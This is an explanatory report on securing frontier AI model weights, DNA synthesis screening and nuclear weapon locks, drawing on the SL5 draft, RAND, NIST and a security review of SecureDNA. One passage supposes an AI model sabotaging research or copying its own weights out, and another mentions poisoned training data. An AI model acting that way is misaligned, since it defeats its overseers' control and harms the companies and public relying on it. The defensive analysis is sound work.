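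The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks within this one, each confined to a single facility, so an intruder on the larger network still hasn't reached them. Work that needs the weights directly, such as training or running the model, happens in an enclave. Most research happens outside, including experiments that AI models run themselves. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, so staff have to move anything large between them on encrypted disks.

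The intruder might next try to run a weight-copying program inside an enclave. Enclave computers run only approved software, and the AI chips check each program's cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the program and that nobody has changed it since. Staff can't write and run code there interactively. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current chips don't prevent this. Two possible solutions are to have the chip also check the order of operations, and to approve only larger blocks of operations that engineers have checked as a whole.

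The chips have other gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, but under the draft, the AI chip should do this even if an attacker controls the host. Commercial chipmakers also don't design their chips to withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years, so an AI company that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its suppliers early.

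Where two facilities share a network link, the data must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. This protects against common-mode failure, because a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the data. If each device had a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could exploit, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000. However, the second device makes the link less reliable. If each device were out of service 1 per cent of the time and blocked traffic when it failed, the link would be down almost 2 per cent of the time. The extra downtime is worth accepting to keep data secret, but not on a link that carries emergency shutdown commands.

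An attacker can also bypass technical defences by recruiting an employee. The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The draft also forbids anyone from being in the protected area alone. Thiergart and colleagues regard these rules as particularly important because a private company can't investigate its staff as a government can. They also count an AI model as a kind of insider if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, but they leave specific defences to later versions of the draft.

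Very little of this security practice is new. The main part of the draft copies measures word for word from NIST's general catalogue and adds notes on how to apply them to AI. The building rules come from the intelligence agencies, and the paired encryptors come from the National Security Agency. This reuse is evidence that general security work can carry over to AI. But the drafters also had to add a good deal that only makes sense for AI, such as requirements for AI chips and a quarantine area for incoming training data, which an attacker might have altered to corrupt the model.

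Several of the hardest problems remain open, and the drafters are candid about them:

- They don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether governments would have to help.
- Nobody can reliably detect training data or prompts that a skilled attacker has designed to subvert a model. The draft requires screening anyway, along with research into better methods.
- They aren't sure that long-distance links can resist a major state even with several encryptors. If they can't, training one model across several sites might become impractical.
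- A company's own security chief would certify its facilities, and the drafters ask whether that gives any real assurance.

The last question may matter most to an outsider, because a company under pressure from competitors would be assessing its own security against a standard whose top level the experts can't agree on.

### A speed limit on outgoing data

The most distinctive measure in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is meant to work even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft.

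The time needed to copy out a model is simply its size divided by the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A thief stealing a 2-terabyte model has to move 16 trillion bits, since a terabyte is 1 trillion bytes and a byte is eight bits. Through an outlet that passes 1 megabit, or 1 million bits, per second, this would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 27 minutes.

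Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a figure, so 1 megabit per second is only an illustration, but it is workable for a research company. At about six bytes a word, it carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text per second, enough for 5,000 people to read the model's answers continuously at four words a second each. But a popular public service with ten million people reading at once would need nearly 2 gigabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the model in under two and a half hours. Spreading the service over many sites would reduce the flow at each, but would also create more copies of the model to guard.

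Even for the research company, 185 days may be too short, because the assumed attacker is willing to spend years on the operation. The attacker might also compress the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, would cut the time to about 46 days, usually with some loss of quality. So the limit would have to be considerably stricter than 1 megabit per second, or the company would need a good chance of detecting the leak within weeks. The draft also calls for monitoring outgoing traffic.

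The limit also applies only to the outlet that the company knows about. It does not stop weights from leaving on an employee's disk or through a hidden channel such as a server's radio emissions. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses a similar problem in a different setting, where inspectors check whether a data centre is complying with an international agreement on AI. The proposed devices for intercepting network traffic are effective only if they catch all or almost all of it.

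Two years earlier, RAND's experts had disagreed about whether speed limits were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, or ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different kind of company. A limit suits a model whose users want a modest amount of text, but is much less suitable for one that serves the public or produces large datasets that researchers need elsewhere.

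This measure also transfers poorly to other fields. It works because model weights are far larger than any data that has to leave the building, and Thiergart and colleagues say that companies would need other controls if that changed. It would be useless on a spacecraft, where a false thruster command might be a few dozen bytes long.

### A sealed data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a building design that would meet SL5 only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is messier because researchers keep changing the code and moving large amounts of data.

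The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Requests have to go in and answers have to come out, so each direction needs its own path. The machine that receives requests from outside can't send anything back, so an attacker who takes it over can't use it to extract the weights directly. The path for answers still needs protection, because it could also carry out pieces of the weights.

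The parts exchange messages under protocols that the designers would verify formally. The researchers also recommend leaving out every feature the facility doesn't need, from the overall concept down to the circuits, to keep the trusted computing base small enough to check. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) also borrowed from another kind of engineering for this problem, using a method from safety engineering.

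RAND accepts that the facility would not suit most customers. It would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and very few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An AI company could not use it to run a consumer chatbot, and could not easily use it to develop its next model.

Some satellites also run software that operators can't safely update, because the satellites are so far away. Here, the software is made unchangeable on purpose, because an attacker could use any route meant for updates. This makes sense if the software is small and the engineers have verified the important parts. It would be dangerous for ordinary software, which has too many flaws to leave unpatched.

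The researchers say that such facilities can be built today with proven technologies, a marked change from RAND's verdict in 2024. The two conclusions are compatible, partly because the earlier study considered all of an AI company's work, including models that serve the public over the internet, while the new design gives up most of that work. The technologies are also proven only individually, not as a complete facility. The researchers recommend that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so a working SL5 data centre is still some way off.

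### What the companies have in place

AI companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence. The most useful recent survey is the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026). It compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models, and finds that none were designed for this purpose. Companies can either secure the building like any other data centre or improvise their own controls, and there is no agreed way to assess the result.

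For instance, standard defences focus on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but in AI training most traffic flows between the chips. The volume is too high for the usual inspection tools, and the internal network often has nowhere to install them. The foundation, like the SL5 Task Force, still recommends starting from NIST's catalogue and adding what is missing.

NIST itself has begun to do this. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft numbered SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Both are laid out in separate zones for computing, storage, access and management, so much of the older analysis applies. The draft also lists what is different or worse in AI data centres. For example, several customers may share the same chips, and each has to trust the model's owner and the building's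 operator. Each server also has small management processors that let staff restart or repair it remotely. An intruder who takes over these processors gets the same control, below the level at which most security software works.

Hardware failures also create a conflict between availability and confidentiality. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failure can halt a training run lasting several weeks. Companies therefore save checkpoints of the model at intervals so that they can resume from the last one. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but creates more copies for a thief to target.

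The NIST draft, which was open for comment until late September 2026, is groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment. A related project covers buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. That division is sensible, but the draft largely leaves out some of the routes that RAND rated most feasible for a top-priority state operation, including bribery and tampering with suppliers' products. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges the US Department of Commerce to map where data-centre components come from and discourage companies from buying them from China.

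In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. That practice would fall short of SL2, a level the experts found largely uncontroversial. However, senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, so the companies are at least interested in the higher levels. The drafters note that contributing doesn't amount to endorsement.

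All this makes it unlikely that any frontier company is near SL5, but it is much less useful for judging whether a given company is at SL2, SL3 or somewhere between. A donor would want to know that before paying for an advanced defence, because a data diode in one building does little good if a copy of the weights is on a laptop in another.

### Gaining the benefit without the weights

Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, rivals might still get much of what they want through distillation. Anyone with access to a model can send it large numbers of questions, collect the answers and train another model on them. Guo and Tomlinson describe the product as a smaller, cheaper model that mimics the original, and note that attackers often use automated queries on a large scale, as in cases that Anthropic has flagged. An air gap around the weights doesn't prevent this, because the company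 itself sends out the answers.

In 2024, RAND's experts rated the feasibility of distillation at only 2 for a standard state operation and 3 for a top-priority one, well below bribery, though they stressed their uncertainty about attacks specific to AI. A company can defend against distillation by limiting requests from each account and looking for patterns that suggest someone is harvesting answers. These defences are also specific to AI, and a general project on control systems would be unlikely to produce them.

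Rivals can also steal the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to research methods and design know-how. Such ideas are valuable because better methods can greatly reduce the computing power a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. The team found 44 routes by which ideas could leak, most of them the same as for weights. Six are new, including questioning an employee in casual conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff.

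Research ideas are easier to steal than model weights because they are much smaller. A limit on transfer speed that delays a 2-terabyte file for half a year would let a page of notes through in a fraction of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, some of whom said that even the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The team's main remedy is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the highest security level, researchers would live on site, face travel restrictions and be barred from working remotely. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so such rules would harm both the researchers and their work.

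The Chinese AI company DeepSeek partly supports the objection, but it also shows that an idea is valuable only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it. Its models nearly matched leading American ones on several benchmarks while using, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power or less, partly because of better methods, including distillation. But the widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run of one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

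Stolen weights don't have that limitation. They give the thief a working model at once, with no research and much less computing to pay for. They can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a prerequisite for protecting a company's ideas. Distillation works only on models that a rival can query. A company that keeps its best model for its own research, as the SL5 draft assumes, prevents rivals from distilling it, at least while the model's outputs also stay inside the company.

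The value of protecting weights thus depends on who might steal them. A terrorist group can't train a frontier model, even with the right ideas, so theft would be one of its few ways to get one before somebody publishes a model of similar ability. SL3 is meant to stop such a group, and an ordinary company can achieve most of it. A major state with its own AI industry can also distil models, recruit staff and imitate methods, and only SL5 is meant to stop its best efforts at theft. The most expensive weight security is therefore easiest to justify for models that companies haven't released, and those companies also need to protect the ideas behind them.

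## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A stolen AI model is ready to run, but someone has to turn a virus's genetic sequence from a file into a physical molecule before it can infect anyone. Most laboratories pay a specialist company to do this, and the company can refuse. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA against known hazards before filling them.

### From an order to a molecule

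To order synthetic DNA, a researcher sends a supplier the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four chemical building blocks. If the supplier accepts the order, a machine adds the blocks one at a time to make strands of DNA. The supplier then checks the DNA and posts it to the researcher. Nearly all of this DNA is used for ordinary research in fields such as medicine and agriculture.

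In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with that experiment because it showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and synthesis companies used it voluntarily.

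*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because that is where a digital sequence becomes physical, however it was designed. Earlier steps are harder to control. The paper cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source, so their developers can't withdraw them.

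An attacker who gets the right DNA past screening still needs considerable laboratory skill to do harm with it. Chan and colleagues regard this as a substantial barrier, although they note one analysis that considers it overstated.

### Recognising a hazard and protecting the check

Screening needs biologists to recognise dangerous sequences and cybersecurity specialists to make sure that nobody can bypass the check, alter its answer or spy on it. Neither group can make up for the other's failures. A well-protected check will still approve a hazard that isn't on its list, and an intruder who can change "refuse" to "accept" can get a dangerous order approved however good the list is.

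Both the orders and the list of hazards used to screen them need to stay secret. An order may reveal what drug a company is working on, and a list that includes newly discovered hazards could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) compares screening with printers that block the copying of banknotes. But new currencies are rare, while biologists regularly learn of new viruses and other threats. The list therefore has to be easy to update everywhere, preferably without letting the companies that use it read it.

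Availability matters less for DNA screening than at a chemical plant or on a spacecraft. If the screening system goes down for an afternoon, the company can hold its orders until the system is working again. Late DNA is inconvenient but seldom dangerous, so refusing orders when in doubt is a sensible rule.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

SecureDNA is a free screening system launched in late 2022. Its developers, Baum and colleagues, are biologists and cryptographers, including Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. By the time they described the system, they had tested it on 67 million base pairs (DNA letters) from orders placed with companies in the United States, Europe and China.

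The DNA maker's software first cuts the order into short overlapping stretches, called windows. A hash function h then turns each window x into a number, h(x). The same window always gives the same number, and nobody can run the function backwards.

SecureDNA protects its hazard list with a secret key, k, which neither the DNA maker nor the customer has. The list contains h(x)^k, the hash of each hazardous window x raised to the power k, so someone without the key can't check guesses against it. Ordinary hashing wouldn't keep the list secret, because the genomes of most known viruses are public. A genome of 30,000 letters contains fewer than 30,000 windows of any given length, so anyone with a copy of an ordinary hashed list could hash all of them on a laptop in moments and see which ones matched.

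The DNA maker now needs h(x)^k for its own windows, without learning k and without showing anyone x. It does this in steps:

1. The software picks a random number r and sends h(x)^r to computers called keyservers. The random power hides, or "blinds", the window.
2. The keyservers raise what they receive to the power k and return h(x)^(rk).
3. The software removes r, which leaves h(x)^k.
4. It sends h(x)^k to the server that holds the hashed hazard list, which reports whether there is a match.

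An example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, h(x) is 3 and the key is 4. The value to look up is 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. The DNA maker picks r = 5 and sends the remainder of 3⁵ = 243, which is 13. The keyservers compute 13⁴ and return its remainder, 18. The DNA maker raises 18 to the 9th power and gets 12, the value to look up. The 9 undoes the 5 because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. Anyone could find the key by trial and error with numbers this small, so SecureDNA uses numbers so large that no ordinary computer could.

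No single keyserver needs the whole key. In the example, one server could hold 1 and another 3. The first would return 13¹ = 13, and the second would return 13³, which leaves 12. Multiplying the two gives 156, which leaves 18, as before. SecureDNA uses a more flexible method that Shamir invented, in which any large enough group of servers can produce the result. With five servers and a threshold of three, a thief would have to break into three, and the system would keep working if two failed. Raising the threshold to four would make theft harder, but the system could then tolerate only one failure.

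If everyone follows the procedure, the parties learn the following:

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the order passed | The rest of the hazard list |
| DNA maker | The full order and the result | The rest of the hazard list |
| A keyserver's operator | How many windows someone is checking | The order, the result or the whole key |
| The hazard-list server's operator | The keyed hashes and which of them match | The letters of the order |
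| The list's curator | The readable hazard list | Customers' orders |

Orders are slightly less protected at the hazard-list server than at the keyservers. The blinding changes every time, but h(x)^k is always the same for a given window, so that server's operator could notice that two orders contain the same window without knowing what it is. If the operator also obtained the key, they could test guesses.

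Some researchers have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, such as developing a vaccine. A biosafety officer can give them an exemption token, a signed digital permit listing the sequences they may have. The researcher submits it with a one-time code from a small physical device, so a stolen permit alone isn't enough to order them.

SecureDNA can't stop a dishonest DNA maker, who can ignore the screening result. It also can't detect a hazard that isn't on its list, because the cryptography only compares numbers.

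### What a security review found

SecureDNA's cryptographers had mathematically proved that their method was secure. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026) examined the system built around it. They presented the work in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a major academic conference. Most of them are computer scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one also works at the US National Security Agency.

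The written descriptions didn't explain the protocols (the exact sequences of messages between the computers) in enough detail to test them. The researchers worked out the protocols from the source code of version 1.0.8, about 64,000 lines with few comments, and from the network traffic of a copy they ran themselves. They then wrote down precisely what each protocol should guarantee.

To check the guarantees, they used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a general-purpose tool developed by the research organisation MITRE with NSA funding. The user describes a protocol, and the tool searches for every essentially different way it could run against an attacker who controls the whole network but can't break the encryption. A single run that violates a guarantee disproves it, and if the search finishes without finding one, the guarantee is proved for that model of the protocol. The method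 checks the logic of the messages, so unlike formal verification of the software, it can miss mistakes in the code.

The main flaw was in how the computers verify each other's identity. The DNA maker's software should be able to verify that it has reached a genuine keyserver or hazard-list server, and the server should be able to verify which DNA maker is connecting. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which usually proves only the server's identity. SecureDNA's designers wrote an extra protocol so that each side would prove its identity to the other. The tool found that the server still could not be sure of the DNA maker's identity, although it confirmed that the protocol worked in the other direction.

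The DNA maker signed a message to prove its identity, but the signature didn't cover enough information to tie it to that particular conversation. It was like a signed letter of introduction that doesn't name the person it is for. A corrupt server could therefore pose as an honest DNA maker.

An impostor could then get around the rate limits, which cap how many windows each DNA maker may check in a day. The limits stop anyone from learning the hazard list by making huge numbers of guesses. Sherman and colleagues demonstrated the flaw with a working attack but rated the risk low. The attacker would first need a corrupt server, and someone who had one could do simpler kinds of damage. Unusual numbers of queries would eventually attract attention, and the list has limited value to an attacker.

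They also found that the hazard-list server's answers weren't firmly tied to the questions. In some circumstances, an attacker on the network might be able to swap one answer for another, so that the DNA maker wrongly accepted or refused an order. This integrity failure would be much worse than a partial leak of the list. The attack would require the software to reconnect in a way that SecureDNA doesn't allow, but a later version might allow it if no one remembered the risk.

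The secrecy of customers' orders held up well. It depends on the blinding, and would survive even if TLS failed.

### Monitoring or prevention

The researchers shared their findings with SecureDNA in the summer of 2025. In his conference talk, Sherman called SecureDNA the most promising screening system but said its team had been slow to engage.

SecureDNA's team replied that they rely heavily on monitoring. Their software raises an alert when a DNA maker's behaviour looks unusual, and staff can cut off access. They said this would catch the attacks on the rate limits and identify the server responsible. They also care less about keeping the list secret than their documents suggest, because most known hazards are already public. They worry mainly about the few new hazards that aren't widely known.

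This is a fair answer on the size of the risk, and Sherman and colleagues largely accept it, but it is less satisfying as a design. The monitoring software isn't public and the team's published description doesn't mention it, so the reviewers had to take its quality on trust. They also point out that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, whereas a flaw in a protocol needs fixing only once.

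SecureDNA did fix this flaw in version 1.1.0 by adopting the reviewers' improved protocol, in which each side's signature covers both parties' credentials and a session identifier. The same tool proved that the new protocol authenticates both sides. The change took about five lines of code. The new version also has an optional mode in which the hazard-list server signs its answer together with a hash of the question. The reviewers hadn't studied this mode, but said it could solve the problem of swapped answers, though somewhat inefficiently.

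The designers could have avoided the identification flaw by using the standard form of TLS that authenticates both sides. They told the reviewers that they had rejected the digital certificates normally used with it, partly because these are complex and have limited support in Rust, the language they used. These are real drawbacks, but writing a replacement, as the designers did, is a task that experts have gotten wrong before.

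### An old mistake in a new system

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that two computers could use to identify each other. Researchers studied it for 17 years before Gavin Lowe, with the help of an analysis tool, found in 1995 that a dishonest participant could use one conversation to impersonate someone in another. The messages again lacked a piece of context, and Sherman and colleagues describe SecureDNA's flaw as similar.

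Needham and Schroeder's protocol had nothing to do with biology. General methods and a general tool were enough to find the modern counterpart of its flaw, and the repair would also make sense for a bank's systems. Nearly all of this kind of work seems to transfer between fields, which is good evidence for the shared project that Ruhl proposed. A team that reviewed protocols for several dangerous technologies could reasonably expect to find such mistakes in some of them.

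The case also shows that a proof may cover only a small part of a system. SecureDNA's mathematical proofs concerned the abstract calculation with h(x), r and k, and the reviewers found no fault with it. The proofs did not cover how a server identifies its callers or how the operators create the key. The design calls for several parties to generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. In the version under review, SecureDNA generated the key in one place and then split it, which reduced the benefit of splitting it. The team said a later update would change this.

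But the repair had only modest value, since the reviewers considered the risk low. A donor would have paid very little to improve a part of the system that was not its weakest.

### Proteins designed by AI

A team led by Microsoft researchers found a gap in screening software that general security work would not have helped to close. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening programs could recognise hazardous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Some could not do so reliably. The developers improved several of the programs during the project, and the average detection rate rose to 97 per cent for the redesigned proteins that, according to computer predictions, were most likely to still work like the originals.

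Only people who understood proteins could find or close this gap. An attacker could have exploited it without stealing a password or forging a message, and SecureDNA's corrected protocol would not have prevented this, because it protects the delivery of a screening result whether or not the result is correct.

Even so, the researchers handled it much as security specialists handle a software flaw. Before publishing, they told the affected developers privately and helped them prepare improvements. A shared security project could teach that procedure to any field, but it could not supply the biological knowledge. Chan and colleagues warn that better AI design tools will soon make stronger screening necessary again.

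### Machines in the customer's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Some cost less than $50,000. Researchers who use one don't have to wait for a delivery, but there may be no outside company that sees what they make.

The machine therefore has to do the check itself or get approval from a screening service. This is a harder security problem than protecting a supplier's website, because someone trying to defeat the check may own the machine and can work on it for as long as they like. Chan and colleagues recommend building tamper-resistant screening into the machine, along with secure user accounts, audit records and regular updates.

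Most of these measures have little to do with DNA. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that an attacker can't subvert even with physical access, and DNA synthesisers need much the same protection. Hardware that resists tampering by its owner is probably one of the better candidates for shared research. Updating a synthesiser is much less risky than updating hardware in orbit, because the manufacturer can replace a machine that fails.

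### Companies that don't screen

Baum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that companies voluntarily screened about 80 per cent of DNA synthesis. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free screening tools, including SecureDNA, as well as commercial ones, so the price of software is little reason not to screen. But staff still have to examine the alerts and question customers, and a company that skips this work can undercut its competitors.

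Screening would catch fewer than about 78 per cent of dangerous orders. That figure comes from multiplying the 80 per cent by Wittmann and colleagues' 97 per cent, which is valid only if malicious customers choose their suppliers at random.

A DNA order usually goes through only the screening tool that its supplier uses, so a good tool at one company can't make up for a poor one at another. Having many screening tools therefore doesn't give the kind of protection that two encryption devices in a row give in the SL5 draft.

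*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets count companies, while the 2024 estimate concerned the amount of synthesis, which a few large companies could dominate. Companies that make very little DNA still matter if they will make any sequence for any customer.

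Sentinel also aims to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. In computer security, by contrast, researchers usually name the vulnerable product once a fix is ready, as they did with NASA's ground software, so that customers know to update. Naming a careless DNA supplier could pressure it to improve, but would also show malicious buyers where to order. A general security team that followed its usual disclosure practice here could do some harm.

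### The law at the end of 2026

The US government encouraged voluntary screening for years before it attached conditions to its research funding. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness office (ASPR), describes rules published in April 2024 for scientists with federal life-science funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules.

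The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in his order. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a screening tool that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

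The policy covers both the biology and the security of screening. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, which is the biological task, and will send testers to try to defeat the screening tools and the suppliers' procedures. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Common standards should improve the weaker tools, but they also create a shared point of failure, since an omission from NIST's list could affect every certified supplier.

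The government is phasing the rules in over 340 days, until October 2027, so they will take time to have much effect. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, describes the reactions of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verified screening, but said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. Gronvall sees screening as one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

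The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to. A future president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

Several bills would go further. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine the bipartisan House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the next session. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

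The industry is unusually willing to accept regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, since a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

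Other governments are also working on screening. A campaign brief from ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission has included it in a proposed biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also discusses efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its home market would have no reason to change.

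In September, Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reported on a more general bipartisan bill, also before Congress, that would direct the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to strengthen the defences of biotechnology companies, biological manufacturing and sensitive genetic data. Better defences could make it harder for an intruder to tamper with a supplier's screening software, but they would do nothing about suppliers that have no such software.

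## Nuclear weapon locks and industrial safety controllers

A DNA supplier can hold any order it has doubts about, but a nuclear-armed government can't respond to every doubt by keeping its weapons locked, because it also wants them to work when it orders their use. Refineries and chemical plants have an easier choice because stopping is usually safe, though a needless shutdown is expensive. Engineers in nuclear weapons and industrial safety have been balancing these risks for decades, and some of their best protections contain no software.

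### Always and never

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, requires a weapon to detonate on its intended target whenever the president authorises it, and to "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Specialists call this the always/never requirement. It demands availability as well as protection against detonation through accidents, such as a fire on a bomber, or misuse by a thief or a rogue officer.

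Early protection against the misuse of nuclear weapons relied mostly on locked rooms. computer.rip's *Nuclear safety* (2023), an essay on the history of weapon design, describes how crews kept the nuclear core of an early bomb in a hardened building with a bank-vault door. Few people had access, and mechanical locks enforced a rule that two people had to be present. (The SL5 draft applies the same rule to AI weights.) Later weapons stayed sealed and fully assembled in storage, so a vault no longer kept the core apart from the rest of the bomb. But sealing the weapon also let designers put a lock inside it.

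Nuclear weapon locks began as mechanical combination locks. According to the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive, the US has increasingly used permissive action links (PALs) since the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the correct codes. Arming a weapon requires entering two different codes at nearly the same time, so no one person can do it alone. The codes usually change on a regular schedule, which limits how long a stolen one stays useful.

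### Strong links and weak links

A code does little to protect a weapon in a plane crash, where burning fuel can melt insulation and send stray current through it. US designers therefore surround the firing system with an "exclusion region", a tough barrier that keeps outside electricity away from it. Power can get in only through strong links, switches that stay open unless they receive a particular signal that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. In the design that Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* outlines, one signal comes through the permissive action link (PAL) and shows that a higher authority has released the weapon, while others come from a crew of at least two. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) also lists sensors that respond to the weapon's environment. A missile warhead, for instance, can stay inert until its sensors register the acceleration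 of a launch.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. It may be a capacitor with components that melt at a fairly low temperature. Suppose, with invented figures, that the capacitor fails at 150°C and the barrier holds until 600°C. If a fire heats both together, the capacitor fails first, and the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way. The barrier therefore doesn't have to survive every fire, as long as it outlasts the capacitor.

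The target is a failure chance below one in a million. According to Citizendium, designers put two sets of links in series and make them very different to avoid a common-mode failure. If the sets fail independently, each needs a failure chance of only about 1 in 1,000.

Donnell (2011), of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that this approach grew out of more than 60 years of accidents, incidents and tests. Security designers have a harder time learning from experience because attackers, unlike fires, adapt to earlier improvements.

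### The price of a stronger lock

The weak link disables the weapon only when nobody would want to use it anyway. But any lock that obstructs a thief can also delay a lawful crew when it needs the weapon, because both are trying to do the same thing.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would need about two months on average to find the right one. If the lock disabled the weapon after ten wrong codes, the thief's chance of guessing the code would fall to 1 in 100,000. But then a panicking crew could disable it by accident, and a saboteur could do it on purpose within two minutes.

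US planners quantify the "always" side. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) discusses a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which the institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the instruction's measures for testing command and control is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. If that probability is 95 per cent and the weapon itself also works 95 per cent of the time, the combined probability of success is about 90 per cent. Requiring an extra code that arrives late or garbled once in 50 times would lower this to about 88 per cent.

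The 1 in 50 figure covers only ordinary faults. An enemy who destroyed the communications that carry the code could disable every weapon waiting for it. Commanders can protect against this by giving the codes to more people in advance, but that weakens the lock.

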